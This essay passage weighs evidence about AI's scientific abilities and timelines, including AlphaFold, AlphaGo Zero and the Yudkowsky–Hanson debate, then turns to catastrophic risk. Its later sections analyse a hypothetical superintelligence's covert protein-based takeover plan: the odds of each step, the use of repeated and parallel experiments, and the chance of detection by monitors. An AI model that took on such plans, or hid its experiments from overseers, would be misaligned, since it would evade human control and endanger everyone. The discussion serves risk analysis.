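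Evidence from physical work is more limited. General-purpose models have designed proteins that bound their targets in laboratory tests, and Anthropic reports that Fable 5.2 designed three working electronic devices from scratch. On RoboDojo, a test in which an AI controls a simulated two-armed robot from camera images, Fable 5.2 did better than most systems built specifically to control robots. Goldfeder and colleagues doubted that a single system could match specialists at tasks as different as protein prediction and folding laundry. The RoboDojo result is some evidence against their view, but the test was only a simulation and some of the specialist systems still did better.

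### Which parts of research these results cover

In almost every case, people had already chosen the question. The Riemann hypothesis had been famous for well over a century, and the diagnostic cases began with a patient who was ill. The stated aim of Terminal-Bench-Science is for agents to do technically demanding work so that scientists can spend more time defining questions, forming hypotheses, and interpreting and communicating results. The benchmark therefore does not measure most of those abilities. The same is largely true of the other benchmarks, and a model's ability to choose good questions is mostly untested. The lack of testing is a reason to be uncertain whether models have this ability, rather than confident that they lack it.

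The most impressive results also come in fields where answers are easy to check. A computer can verify a Lean proof without assessing its importance. Automatic scoring was one of the conditions that made protein structure prediction solvable, and it seems to help general-purpose models too. In most of biology, testing a proposed mechanism takes weeks or months. Success in mathematics is therefore weaker evidence of ability in biology than in computer science, where programs can often be checked quickly.

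The results cover more than calculation. Models now perform at a high level both at proving old conjectures and at deciding which test to order next for a patient. Proving an old conjecture requires ideas that generations of mathematicians missed. Choosing a test is like designing a small experiment, since the doctor has to pick the observation that would best distinguish between the remaining explanations.

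These results are also evidence of breadth, which AlphaFold could not provide. A single Anthropic model made progress on problems as different as black holes and electronic circuits, so it is difficult to explain each success by some special feature of the task.

### A general-purpose model that uses a structure predictor

In *Quo Vadis?*, Jedlička (2026) sorts scientific AI by its role in research. Specialised systems such as AlphaFold do one task, assistants respond to a scientist's requests, agents carry out longer projects, and hybrid systems also control laboratory robots. The categories overlap, and one system can contain another. Jedlička also treats AlphaFold's development as part of a shift from narrow AI towards more universal systems, since later versions borrowed methods from the networks behind language models. But AlphaFold 3 can still only predict molecular structures, even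 though it shares methods with more general systems.

An agent can use a narrow model as a tool. In Anthropic's protein-design experiment, the Claude models ran specialised programs to generate candidate proteins, used structure predictors to judge which would fold and bind, and selected the designs for the laboratory.

The designs succeeded against 14 of the 15 targets, partly because researchers tested many of them in the laboratory. If each design had an independent one-in-four chance of binding, a batch of ten would contain at least one that worked 94% of the time (1 − 0.75¹⁰). The success rate therefore depended on how many designs people were willing to make and test, as well as on how good the designs were.

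Whether the "system" in this experiment is narrow, superhuman or close to general depends on what one counts as part of it.

| What counts as the system | Better than experts at predicting structures? | Its part in the project |
|---|---|---|
| The structure predictor | Yes, for most single proteins | Predicts a shape for each sequence it receives |
| The Claude model without specialist programs | No | Can plan, write code and interpret results, but predicts structures poorly |
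| The Claude model with the programs | Yes | Designs candidates and chooses which to test |
| All of these, with the people and the laboratory | Yes | Also sets the targets, makes the proteins and measures binding |

The structure predictor has no general scientific ability in any row. The Claude model has some in every row where it appears, and it gains a superhuman skill when it can use the programs. The complete arrangement does all of the research, but only because it includes scientists.

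It is fair to credit Claude with the skill of a structure predictor it uses, because biologists use the same programs and most of them could not predict a protein's shape without one. Under Burnell and colleagues' rule that people and AI should have the same tools, a model with a structure predictor should be compared with a biologist who has one too. Both then have the same superhuman skill, and any difference between them comes from choosing problems, judging candidates and learning from failures.

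So a better structure predictor would make both sides more productive without showing which is the better scientist. A narrow system's limits also do not show that AI as a whole is far from general scientific ability. AlphaFold cannot choose a drug target or interpret an experiment, but whether AI can do these things depends on the models that call it. AlphaFold cannot prove theorems either, but by 2026 it was clear that this did not mean AI was far from proving important ones. Evidence that AI is far from general scientific ability has to come from the weaknesses of general-purpose models, such as their failures in long, unstructured research, and those weaknesses need retesting with each new generation.

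## Deciding how far to change one's beliefs

AlphaFold's success should hardly change anyone's view of how soon AI will do research across all of science. It should noticeably raise estimates of how far machines can outdo people at predicting physical systems. The difference comes from how surprising the success would have been if each belief were false. The likelihood ratio measures this:

likelihood ratio = P(observation, if the hypothesis is true) / P(observation, if the hypothesis is false)

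The calculation uses odds, the probability that a hypothesis is true divided by the probability that it is false. A probability of 30% is odds of 0.3/0.7, or about 0.43. Bayes' rule, a theorem of probability, then gives

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

A ratio of 1 changes nothing, however impressive the observation is.

### A worked example

The probabilities here are illustrations, not estimates. Someone starts by giving 30% to hypothesis A, that general scientific AI will arrive within ten years, and 50% to hypothesis B, that many physical modelling tasks have large headroom.

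| Hypothesis | Observation | Probability if true | Probability if false | Ratio | Change in belief |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | A narrow system beats the experts at one modelling task | 0.9 | 0.75 | 1.2 | 30% to 34% |
| A | One system masters many unrelated scientific tasks without retraining | 0.5 | 0.05 | 10 | 30% to 81% |
| B | A narrow system beats the experts at one modelling task | 0.8 | 0.3 | 2.7 | 50% to 73% |

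In the top row, the odds rise from 0.43 to 0.51, which is a probability of 0.51/1.51, or 34%. A narrow success is almost as likely if A is false as if A is true, because the things that make it possible, such as a large archive of solved cases, can exist long before general scientific AI. For example, Deep Blue beat the world chess champion in 1997.

The same success is stronger evidence of headroom, meaning room to improve on experts' predictions. If experts in most fields already predicted almost as well as possible, few machines could beat them. Each machine that does is a reason to think other tasks have room for improvement too, and a larger margin is stronger evidence.

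Anyone who thinks AlphaFold shows that general AI is near has to dispute the 0.75 probability that a narrow system would have beaten the experts even without general AI on the way. Going from 30% to 60% takes a likelihood ratio of 3.5, so that probability would have to be about 0.26. The record of chess and Go programs makes such a low figure hard to believe.

Failure would have been more informative than success. If narrow systems had kept losing to the experts, the ratio for A would have been 0.1/0.25 = 0.4, and belief in A would have fallen from 30% to 15%.

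General-purpose models have already produced results in mathematics, black-hole physics and circuit design that partly match the observation in the middle row. Someone whose starting estimate of 30% takes those results into account can't count them again to reach 81%.

### Correcting the ratio

These ratios assume that someone picked the task before knowing the result, but researchers report successes far more often than failures. Suppose ten teams each try a different task, with a 30% chance of success if B is true and a 10% chance if it is false. If we choose one team in advance and it succeeds, the ratio is 3. But the chance that at least one of the ten succeeds is 97% if B is true and 65% if it is false, so the ratio is 1.5 for a reader who hears only that some team succeeded.

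McGreivy's failed attempts in plasma physics appeared only on a poster, so someone who reads only published papers would miss them. Contests like CASP reduce this bias by scoring every entrant, but some bias remains because people are more likely to organise contests for tasks that look solvable.

Repeated wins by one method are also weaker evidence than they seem, because after the first win, another is likely whether or not B is true. Suppose four AI weather models, all trained on the same archive, beat the same physics-based forecast. Applying the ratio of 2.7 once for each win would raise the probability of B from 50% to 98%. If each of the three later wins instead has a probability of 0.9 if B is true and 0.8 if B is false, the probability of B rises only to 79%. A win by a different method on a different kind of task would add much more.

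Forecasts deserve more weight than explanations made after the result is known. A forecaster has to commit to a probability in advance. After the result, a supporter of almost any theory can find a version of it that fits, and could often have done the same for the opposite result.

*Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, a review of predictions from a long debate about AI, compares the two views by how surprised a believer in each would have been by what happened. It also advises ignoring people who claim a great track record without pointing to specific predictions.

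### AlphaGo Zero as evidence

The debate between Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson ran from 2008 to 2013. Yudkowsky expected that a single AI might improve enough within weeks or hours to leave the rest of the world behind, an event they called "FOOM". Hanson expected AI to improve through accumulated knowledge and many specialised components from many companies, so that no single project got far ahead.

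In October 2017 DeepMind announced AlphaGo Zero, a Go program that learned without any human games. It played against itself, looked ahead to find better moves than its neural network had suggested, and trained the network to suggest those moves next time. Earlier versions used separate networks to choose moves and judge positions, but AlphaGo Zero needed only one. It surpassed the best human players after three days, running on four of Google's AI chips.

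Yudkowsky (2017), in *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate*, took AlphaGo Zero as evidence for his side of the debate. He argued that the program had discarded centuries of human Go knowledge and become stronger, and that one laboratory had pulled far ahead with a simple design, without buying parts from a whole industry. Within about two years, Go programs had gone from never seriously challenging a professional to being so far ahead of human players that their developers lost interest in the contest. He accepted that AlphaGo Zero was not a general AI.

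Hanson replied that computer science already had many simple, general tools that beat people at particular tasks. Programs sort lists better than anyone can, and linear regression, which fits a straight line to data, makes better predictions than people do in many fields. He saw AlphaGo Zero as one more such tool. He thought broad ability would need complicated combinations of tools, and that human-level AI might take centuries at past rates of progress, averaged over all fields.

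Yudkowsky and Hanson's disagreement is easier to judge if speed and breadth are considered separately. The program's speed surprised both sides. Yudkowsky wrote that he would have lost money betting against it, so he can't claim to have predicted it. But a result that surprises everyone can still favour one side. If it had a 10% chance on his view and a 5% chance on Hanson's, the likelihood ratio is 2, which is modest evidence that AI can improve quickly once someone finds the right design.

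The ratio is close to 1 on breadth. Hanson's view allowed for an occasional simple tool that was superhuman at one thing. Go was an especially favourable task because its rules are exact, a computer can score every game, and self-play supplies unlimited practice.

Yudkowsky anticipated part of this objection. He suggested that Hanson's side could fall back on the claim that many facts about the real world are slow to gather, however fast an AI thinks. He asked people to write that claim down and watch for evidence against it. AlphaFold depended on an archive that took biologists half a century to fill, so it was not evidence against the claim.

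In a comment on the post, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz thought the method should work on chess with almost no changes, and wondered why DeepMind had not reported trying, since laboratories don't publish their failures. Another commenter expected a conventional chess program to win if both had equal hardware. In December a version of the method called AlphaZero beat Stockfish, then a leading chess program, after about a day of training.

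Mowshowitz's forecast did well. The doubter's forecast remained untested because, by the doubter's own rough estimate, AlphaZero had about 5,000 times as much processing power as Stockfish. With that much power, Stockfish might have been about as strong as AlphaZero.

The chess result showed that the method carried over to other board games, though DeepMind trained a separate network for each one. Language models provided much better evidence on breadth. In 2020 Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster of AI progress, commented under Yudkowsky's post that GPT-3 fitted the same pattern. It had a simple, standard design, used a lot of computing power, and beat many specialised programs without extra training for their tasks. That result was improbable on Hanson's view, so it counts heavily against his claim that breadth needs complicated combinations.

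But GPT-3 learned from a huge amount of human writing, whereas AlphaGo Zero learned without human examples. In 2017, a commenter pointed out that people learn most of what they know from other people, and that a general AI would have to do the same. That comment was a better guide to what came next than AlphaGo Zero was.

*Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* judges that Hanson's predictions did a little better overall. Yudkowsky was right that Cyc, a huge database of hand-entered facts, was not a promising route to AI, but Hanson was right that improvements would spread easily between projects, and he put more emphasis on computing power. Yudkowsky had estimated that a mind about as intelligent as a person's could probably run on a 2008 desktop computer, and perhaps on a 1996 one. A reader who remembered only AlphaGo Zero would have thought Yudkowsky's record much better than it was.

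### The protein-folding forecast of 2008

Yudkowsky says he was on record by 2008 as expecting superintelligence to solve protein folding. As he tells it, people asked how he knew the problem was solvable, and then AlphaFold 2 solved it while far below superintelligence.

In the book chapter *Artificial intelligence as a positive and negative factor in global risk*, Yudkowsky (2008; draft 2006) imagines how an AI much more intelligent than people might build molecular machines. The AI would start by solving protein folding well enough to write DNA sequences whose proteins perform chosen jobs in a complex chemical system.

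The chapter presents this as one possible route, without giving it a date or a probability. The route concerns protein design rather than structure prediction. Yudkowsky has since written that AlphaFold 2 did not solve the full problem, because a user can't enter a chemical function and get back a protein that performs that function in its surroundings.

He also recalls claiming only that a superintelligence could find special proteins whose folding was unusually predictable, and thinking that this was the hardest step of the route. If he remembers correctly, AlphaFold 2 exceeded his forecast by predicting the structures of ordinary biological proteins, but fell short of it on protein design.

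Which view the outcome supports depends on the alternatives considered. The table compares three views of difficult molecular problems in general, each with a starting probability of one in three. The numbers are again illustrative.

| View | Chance of a narrow system like AlphaFold 2 by 2020 | Probability afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Most such problems are beyond any practical method | 0.1 | 11% |
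| Most are solvable, but only by a superintelligence | 0.2 | 22% |
| Most are solvable by narrow methods | 0.6 | 67% |

If narrow methods can solve a problem, a superintelligence can too, since it could build the narrow system. The probability that a superintelligence could solve most of these problems is therefore the sum of the last two rows, which rises from 67% to 89%. But the probability that the problems require a superintelligence falls from 33% to 22%.

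The outcome supports Yudkowsky's confidence in what a superintelligence could do, but it more directly supports the view that narrow methods suffice. It clearly counts against the view that the problem was unsolvable.

*A critique of Yudkowsky's protein folding heuristic* argues that evolved proteins were an unusually easy case. If so, the support for either view is weaker, because a narrow system might well have succeeded even if most other molecular problems are intractable. Changing the middle column to 0.3, 0.4 and 0.6 gives final probabilities of 23%, 31% and 46%. The probability that a superintelligence could solve most such problems then rises only from 67% to 77%.

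Yudkowsky has also used AlphaFold's success against critics of his claims about molecular machines. He argues that their reasoning would have led them to say in 2008 that even a superintelligence couldn't predict protein structures. This is a fair criticism of any argument that rests only on how complicated molecules are, because the same argument would have wrongly ruled out predicting protein structures. But it doesn't apply to the objection that a particular design problem lacks the data AlphaFold had, since someone who raised that objection could have expected AlphaFold to succeed.

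### Patel, Erdil and the results in mathematics

In November 2026 the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel shortened his AI forecasts in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (Patel, 2026). He writes that earlier in the year he would have put superintelligence at least most of a decade away. He now expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and the best experts in every field by 2030.

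A major reason was progress in mathematics. In two years, models had gone from struggling with high-school competition problems to solving, in 88 hours, one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, each of which carries a million-dollar prize.

Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, still sees an even chance of full automation by 2040. Patel (2026) brought him together with Kokotajlo in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*. Erdil gives about a 20% chance to an intelligence explosion before 2029 that produces AI more competent than any human expert, while Kokotajlo gives it more than 50%.

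Erdil has moved in the same direction as Patel. In an earlier interview with Patel, Erdil expected AGI to take another three decades, and *Summary of Epoch's AI timelines podcast* gives a similar figure of 30 to 35 years or more. These forecasts may not all be for exactly the same event, but a median of 2040 is only 14 years away.

The remaining gap is small enough that one observation with a likelihood ratio of 4 would raise Erdil's probability from 20% (odds of 0.25) to 50% (odds of 1). Both debaters agreed that the difference was not huge.

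Mathematics has not closed the gap because the forecast of an explosion has at least two parts:

P(explosion) = P(AI automates AI research soon) × P(progress then speeds up enormously)

Suppose two people both give the first part a probability of 0.8, but one gives the second part 0.2 and the other gives it 0.7. Their forecasts are then 16% and 56%, similar to Erdil's and Kokotajlo's. If the results in mathematics had raised each person's probability for the first part from 0.4 to 0.8, both forecasts would have doubled, and one would still be 3.5 times the other. These probabilities are invented, but Erdil does think the main disagreement is about the second part.

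#### Would AI be able to do AI research?

Patel supports the first part by arguing that AI research resembles the mathematics that models already do well. Much of the research, he says, consists of persistently trying many ideas and connecting methods from neighbouring fields, then checking whether a number improves. He cites the AI researcher Sholto Douglas, who thinks people could have invented the transformer two years earlier from ideas already in circulation. If Patel is right, the mathematical results would be improbable unless AI were also close to automating its own development, so their likelihood ratio is high.

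The philosopher Toby Ord objects that there is very little evidence that current AI can ask powerful questions or open up new fields of mathematics. Patel answers that models solved a Millennium Prize problem without that ability. He adds that AI companies care less about new theory than mathematicians do, because a training method that works is valuable to them even if nobody understands why it works. That is a good answer for small improvements to existing methods, but it is less convincing if reaching superintelligence takes an idea as new as group theory was in mathematics.

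Another critic, Cindy Wu, argues that most of the work in building AGI is turning vague goals into measures that a system can't cheat. The mathematical results provide little evidence about whether AI can do this, because a famous conjecture already has a defined goal. If Wu is right, these results would be nearly as likely whether or not AI could soon do AI research, so the likelihood ratio would be close to 1.

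In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, Patel (2026) replies that good measures already exist, such as how well a model predicts text it was not trained on. He also describes a study he funded of models' initial training on large collections of text. It found that better data explained more of the progress since 2019 than better network designs did. The data improved mainly because researchers found better ways to filter and artificially generate text, work that AI researchers can do without expertise in other subjects.

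Predicting text better is not the same as becoming a better scientist, though, so Wu's objection still has force outside that initial training.

Direct evidence comes from inside the companies. Patel reports that METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, spent three months embedded at Anthropic. METR concluded that the company was progressing twice as fast on well-scoped tasks as a year earlier, and that its extensive use of AI probably caused most of the acceleration.

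Anthropic reported that its own model, Claude, led more than 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February. These figures are about AI research itself, so they are better evidence that AI can do part of it than any theorem is. By the same figures, people still led most of the work.

#### Would progress then speed up enormously?

Erdil's main doubt is about a software-only singularity, in which AI keeps finding better ways to use a roughly fixed supply of computer chips and real-world data. Each improvement would produce a better AI researcher, which would find the next improvement sooner. Erdil describes the result as something like ten years of progress in six months, and gives it a 10–20% chance over the next three years.

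Whether such a loop speeds up depends on how quickly good ideas become harder to find. If one doubling of AI's ability takes a year and each later doubling takes half as long as the one before, the total time for any number of doublings stays under two years:

1 + ½ + ¼ + ⅛ + … = 2

If each doubling takes 20% longer than the last, progress slows even though AI is doing the research. In *Recursive Self-Improvement* (2008), Yudkowsky argued that a self-improving AI should "either flatline or FOOM", because steady progress would require returns to diminish at exactly the right rate.

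The twofold speed-up at Anthropic is neither of these so far, but it doesn't refute him, since he was writing about AI that had taken over its own improvement. It is also far below the twentyfold speed-up that Erdil describes. A company would see a twofold speed-up on the way to a twentyfold one, but also if the gains were about to level off, so the observation does little to show which will happen.

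A mathematical proof is even less informative on this point, because it cannot show how much the need for training runs will hold back AI research. Checking an idea in that field often requires an expensive run, and faster thinking doesn't make the chips run faster.

Part of the disagreement may also be that the forecasts are about different events. Patel expects a year with as much progress as there was from GPT-3 to GPT-6, which came out about six years apart. That is roughly a sixfold speed-up, much less than Erdil's twentyfold, and someone could consistently expect the sixfold speed-up while doubting the twentyfold one.

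#### A narrow skill with general effects

Patel calls even GPT-6 a narrow intelligence because it can solve Millennium Prize problems but can't edit his videos. GPT-6 is not narrow in the way AlphaFold is, but his argument depends on progress at one kind of task leading to progress at all the others.

AI research could have this effect because its product is better AI. Researchers invented the transformer for translation, and it later proved useful for generating text and images. Developers first built reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, for school mathematics and simple programming, and these models also proved useful elsewhere.

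A superhuman result in AI research should have a much higher likelihood ratio for hypothesis A than one in protein folding or weather forecasting, because a system that is better at AI research might help people build better language models, and a better structure predictor would not.

The earlier corrections also apply to the results in mathematics. OpenAI's 722 manuscripts came from one internal model, so they amount to far fewer than 722 independent pieces of evidence. Companies also choose which results to announce, but this selection is less of a worry for the most famous problems, because mathematicians had singled them out long before any model could attempt them.

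### Observations that would discriminate well

A useful observation is one that the competing views expect with very different probabilities. Some of the predictions in the debate are poor tests for this reason. Erdil expects that by the end of 2027 AI will be able to beat any video game on Steam, a large online shop, and to control robots that fold laundry at roughly human speed. Kokotajlo expects at least as much, so success would barely separate them, although failure would count against both. These would be better tests:

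- **Progress with a fixed supply of chips.** If a company's AI kept improving faster and faster for a year while its computing power stayed the same, that would be strong evidence against Erdil's position. At present, spending on chips and help from AI are both growing, which makes it hard to tell their effects apart.
- **Learning speed on an unfamiliar game.** Patel proposes measuring how fast an AI masters a video game it has never seen. Matching a person's learning time would be better evidence of general ability than eventually winning.
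- **Rediscovery from old data.** Patel also suggests training a model only on material from before 1700 and seeing how quickly it arrives at general relativity. If it succeeded, nobody could put the result down to memory of the answer.
- **Unrelated modelling tasks without large archives.** Outsiders would choose the tasks in advance, and one system would attempt all of them without retraining. Success would be strong evidence for hypothesis A, because the usual explanation for a narrow success would not apply.
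- **A complete record of attempts.** For hypothesis B, researchers could list 20 modelling tasks before anyone tries them, then publish every result against the best expert method. Fifteen clear wins would mean far more than fifteen wins collected from journals.
- **Questions that specialists adopt.** If researchers regularly took up questions posed by AI, without knowing where they came from, and those questions led to important work, Ord's objection would lose most of its force.

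## Applying the result to catastrophic risk

People who worry about catastrophe from AI cite systems like AlphaFold in connection with two dangers. The first is that someone uses a narrow system to do harm, for example by designing a dangerous biological agent. The system needs no general scientific ability for this, because the person supplies it. The second is that a general system far better than people at modelling the physical world acts against them, which requires the system itself to have a great deal of general scientific ability.

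### Misuse of biological design tools

AlphaFold cannot choose a problem or run a project, but that does not protect anyone from a user who can do both. A narrow tool's success can therefore matter a lot for misuse, even though it is weak evidence about general AI. How much danger the tool adds depends on how much work the user still has to do after using it.

According to the second International AI Safety Report, by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), designs from biological AI tools often fail to work, so they need laboratory testing. Testing AI designs is still much faster than designing by hand, so the tools speed up research, including research that could be misused. Some experts think novices still face serious obstacles in getting equipment and regulated materials and in carrying out complex procedures.

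Hill and Stein found that AlphaFold had a modest effect on biological research, as one would expect from automating one step among many. The same reasoning applies to a weapons project, which also has many steps. But that reasoning is less reassuring when a skilled group lacks only the step the tool performs. Experts still disagree about whether AI mainly makes such groups more efficient or mainly helps people who know little.

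Narrow tools also have fewer safeguards than general-purpose models. Bengio and colleagues cite a study that rated 23% of the best-performing biological tools as having high potential for misuse. Of those, 61.5% were fully open source. The ratings reflect what the tools can do and who can get them, not actual misuse. Another study found safeguards of any kind in only 3% of 375 tools. Narrow tools are harder to safeguard partly because a program that receives only a molecular sequence has no information about the user's purpose, while a chatbot may recognise a suspicious request from its wording.

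General-purpose agents can now operate the narrow tools, as the Claude models did in Anthropic's protein-design experiment, so people can use specialised software by describing what they want. Bengio and colleagues found little research on how much easier agents make the tools to use, and almost none of the existing tests cover a whole workflow involving several AI systems. The tests could therefore overstate or understate the danger.

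The evidence about general-purpose models became more worrying during 2025. Early studies found that people with an AI model did little or no better than people with only the internet. A later study found that a model without its usual safeguards helped substantially with tasks that stand in for parts of weapons development. Several companies added safeguards to new models that year because their tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices. Doing well on stand-in tasks is still very different from building a real weapon, and laws and treaties limit how realistic researchers can make the tests.

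Some defences work whichever tool an attacker uses, because they target the physical steps that a design program cannot perform. Companies that make synthetic DNA can screen their orders, and health agencies can watch for unusual outbreaks.

### What a machine would need to act against people

Bengio and colleagues use "loss of control" to mean that AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining it is impossible or extremely costly. This would require systems that can hide their behaviour, carry out long plans and resist attempts to stop them. The systems would also need a tendency to use those abilities harmfully, and people would have to deploy them where they could do so. In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues judged that AI systems showed early signs of these abilities, but not at the level needed. General-purpose models have improved greatly since then, so that judgement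 may be out of date.

AlphaFold has none of these abilities. Its success is instead relevant to how powerful a hostile general system's inventions could be. If physical modelling can still be improved a lot, such a system might design things that no human engineer could. That would make the system more dangerous if it existed, but it is little reason to expect one sooner.

### Molecular machines with almost no experiments

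Yudkowsky's best-known example of such technology is in *AGI Ruin*. In it, a superintelligence with access to the internet designs a set of proteins, orders them from a commercial laboratory, and persuades someone who doesn't know their purpose to combine them. The proteins form a simple molecular factory that builds tougher machines. These machines multiply using sunlight and air, spread around the world and kill everyone at once. Yudkowsky calls this a lower bound, meaning that a real superintelligence would find a plan at least as good.

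The plan is meant to explain how an AI could manage without people. An AI that killed everyone with a pandemic or a nuclear war would lose the workers who run its power stations and make its chips. While it depends on them, people have time to study it, correct it or switch it off. Machines that build other machines would end that dependence, and if the AI needed almost no experiments to invent them, people would have little warning.

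Yudkowsky points out that fewer critics have doubted the protein step since AlphaFold 2. That is a fair point about predicting protein shapes, which his 2008 forecast also concerned. But the plan also needs proteins that perform a task together, then a working factory made of them, then machines of a kind nobody has built.

Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, looked briefly into that last stage, atomically precise manufacturing, a proposed technology for building large objects from parts placed with atomic precision. It found little consensus on whether the technology is feasible, how to develop it, or when it might arrive.

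The best argument that something of the kind is possible comes from biology. *Nanotechnology and Protein Synthesis*, an online supplement to Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, points to algae, which are solar-powered factories about a thousandth of a millimetre wide that can copy themselves in less than a day. Natural selection can also only make small changes that are useful straight away, a limit engineers don't share. In 1998 the nanotechnology researcher Robert Freitas designed an artificial red blood cell, a tiny pressure vessel of diamond or sapphire-like material. By his calculation, it would deliver 236 times as much oxygen as a natural cell of the same volume.

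This is an estimate of headroom, in the sense used for band gaps, meaning how far biology is from a physical limit. It doesn't show how to reach that limit. The supplement acknowledges that Freitas's exact design might not work and that making flawless diamond is much harder than describing it.

titotal, the computational physicist who wrote about band gaps, is sceptical of the scenario but gives more than 95% to the possibility of some self-replicating machine more impressive than bacteria. For machines made of diamond-like material, titotal's figure is at most 10%. So the two sides are closer on what physics allows than on how many experiments it would take to build it.

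### Data that nobody has collected

The blogger dankrad argues that the plan fails for lack of data. A very intelligent system can learn more from each observation than people can, but it cannot learn from observations nobody has made. Designing a new kind of molecular machine requires knowing how its parts interact with each other and their surroundings, and nobody has measured this for parts that don't exist yet.

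Engineers can often build a complicated circuit board that works the first time because manufacturers have tested every chip on it and published how it behaves. No such data exist for the parts of molecular machines. Simulation could supply them in principle, since physicists know the relevant laws, but exact calculations are far too slow and approximate ones need checking against experiments.

The conditions behind AlphaFold's success support dankrad's argument. Artificial molecular factories have no solved cases and no evolutionary record, and a computer cannot score a design for one without a trustworthy simulation.

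An attempt in the 2000s to build a molecular factory shows what kind of information is missing. A small group of researchers planned to build objects from diamond a few atoms at a time, and hoped to have factories on sale by 2030. Most of their work was theoretical. They designed and simulated a tool for placing two carbon atoms on a diamond surface. The best version failed four times out of five in one simulation, but succeeded every time in a later, more detailed one.

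Nobody could find out which simulation was right. Philip Moriarty, a physicist at the University of Nottingham, led the group's only experimental team, which spent ten months on diamond and got a few blurred images of the surface. The microscope's very fine tip often lost its shape. On silicon, researchers can restore the tip by pressing it gently into the surface, but diamond is too hard for that, so the team had to move the tip to a piece of metal, repair it and start again. The team had more success after switching to silicon. A superintelligence might have foreseen the trouble with the tip, but the simulations of the tool did not show it.

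This objection is strong against a plan with no experiments, but weaker as an estimate of how long the work would take, because the project was small and short of money. Yudkowsky's 1999 guess that molecular nanotechnology would arrive by 2010 was also a poor forecast. dankrad expects top laboratories to be needed for at least several years, but thinks automated factories, better robots or further research on molecular machines could remove that need.

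### Five predictions in a row

titotal's objection is that the plan depends on a chain of difficult predictions, and a failure anywhere breaks it. The AI has to predict:

1. how people will react to its requests
2. whether the proteins will form a working factory
3. whether that factory can build a better one
4. whether the better one can make an effective weapon
5. whether the weapon will reach everyone on Earth at the same time

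titotal guesses that the first prediction is feasible, the second unlikely, and the fourth and fifth probably impossible to compute in practice. Mistakes at the third stage would cost little, so the AI could afford some. Overall, titotal puts the chance that at least one step is beyond practical computation above 99%.

If a plan has n independent steps that each succeed with probability p, the whole plan succeeds with probability pⁿ. A five-step plan works 59% of the time if each step has a 90% chance of success, but only about 3% of the time if each has a 50% chance. Its chance falls below 1% if the steps average less than about 40% each, so titotal's conclusion is less extreme than it sounds.

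But the steps may not be independent. A system with an excellent model of molecules would probably do well at every molecular step, and a system with a poor one would do badly at most of them. In the extreme case, half of the systems would get every step right and half would get every step wrong, so the whole plan would have the same 50% chance of success as each step.

The fifth step also sets a very high standard by requiring the weapon to kill practically everyone at the first attempt. titotal acknowledges that an AI could choose a less demanding plan, doubts that a real AI would pick the molecular one, and suggests studying other plans in the same way. The *If Anyone Builds It* supplement makes the related point that, in engineering, a thousand approaches can fail as long as one works. If ten independent plans each had a 3% chance of success, there would be about a 26% chance that at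 least one would succeed. But an AI acting in secret might not get ten attempts, since the first failure could expose it.

### What experiments buy and what they cost

Experiments between the steps change the arithmetic completely. If the AI can test each stage before starting the next, and try again when a test fails, then with up to k tries per stage the chance of finishing is

[1 − (1 − p)ᵏ]ⁿ

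The table gives this chance for five stages, assuming that the tries are independent.

| Chance that one try works | 1 try per stage | Up to 3 tries | Up to 10 tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 59% | 99.5% | Almost 100% |
| 50% | 3% | 51% | 99.5% |
| 20% | 0.03% | 3% | 57% |

If each of five stages has a 50% chance of working, a project that repeats each stage until it works needs ten tries on average. At one month per try, that takes ten months. Without tests between the stages, the AI would learn only whether the finished product worked. It would need 32 complete attempts on average, or more than 13 years at five months each.

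So a plan that looks hopeless in one step can be quite feasible as a research programme, but the experiments take time and may be noticed. If each experiment carries a 5% risk that someone notices what it is for, the chance of discovery is 40% after ten experiments and 92% after 50. titotal concludes that watching for suspicious experiments could be a valuable safety measure, especially if people use other AI systems to help.

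Yudkowsky and Soares expect the testing phase to be short. *Won't AIs be limited by their ability to design and run experiments?*, from the same supplement, suggests combining many tests in one order, building devices that run tests faster, and preparing for each of the ten most likely results. Parallel testing can save time. If a quarter of designs work and the AI tests them in batches of ten, all five stages succeed on the first attempt 75% of the time, which takes five rounds of work instead of the 20 that single tests would need on average. But if all ten designs in a batch rely on the same mistaken assumption, they will all fail, and the batch will be no better than a single test.

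Secrecy matters only if the AI has to hide its work. A company or government might ask an AI to develop molecular machines and give it laboratories. *AGI Ruin* also considers this case dangerous. Monitoring for hidden experiments wouldn't help, because people would have approved the experiments. They would instead have to notice that something was wrong with the results or the designs.

### Designs chosen because they are easy to predict

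A designer has to predict only the molecules in the design, not every molecule. Yudkowsky says his 2008 claim covered only proteins chosen because their folding was easy to predict. Similarly, engineers can use pipes without predicting how the water inside will swirl, because the pipe keeps the swirling within limits and the water still comes out of the tap.

Suppose a program is right about half of all designs, but its confidence score picks out one design in a thousand on which it is right 99% of the time. The designer can discard the other 999. If a plan needs five designs, the program would be right about all five 95% of the time when the designer selects them this way, compared with 3% when they are chosen at random. This is a good answer to any argument based on average accuracy. It also weakens the band gap example, since titotal asked for 1% accuracy on any material, and a designer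 could use only materials that existing methods handle well.

The strength of the reply depends on whether predictable parts can do the job. Current results in protein design are mixed. Even after the Claude models had used structure predictors to select candidates, most of the individual designs failed to bind. Binding is also much simpler than building something. A molecular factory has to pick parts up, hold them firmly and release them, so its bonds must be strong at one moment and weak at the next. The designer also can't choose human bodies, the weather or the person mixing the proteins for their predictability.

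A superintelligence might also find better approximations. People keep finding them, such as Skala and the schemes for combining calculations of different quality, and an AI could check a new method against the many published measurements. Once it understood a set of basic parts, it could stop simulating them in detail, just as circuit designers use a simple description of each transistor instead of calculating the motion of its electrons.

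That is the same catalogue of well-understood parts that dankrad says is missing. The central dispute is whether an AI could compile it by calculation or would have to make the parts and measure them. Existing data might provide much of the information needed for parts similar to natural proteins. For materials nobody has made, some measurement seems unavoidable, though no one knows how much.

### Drexler's view

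Eric Drexler, whose 1992 book *Nanosystems* is the classic analysis of molecular machines, proposed in 1981 protein design as the route to building them. In *AI has unblocked progress toward generative nanotechnologies*, he writes that this route was blocked for 40 years because proteins were so hard to design, and that AlphaFold and newer design programs have now opened it.

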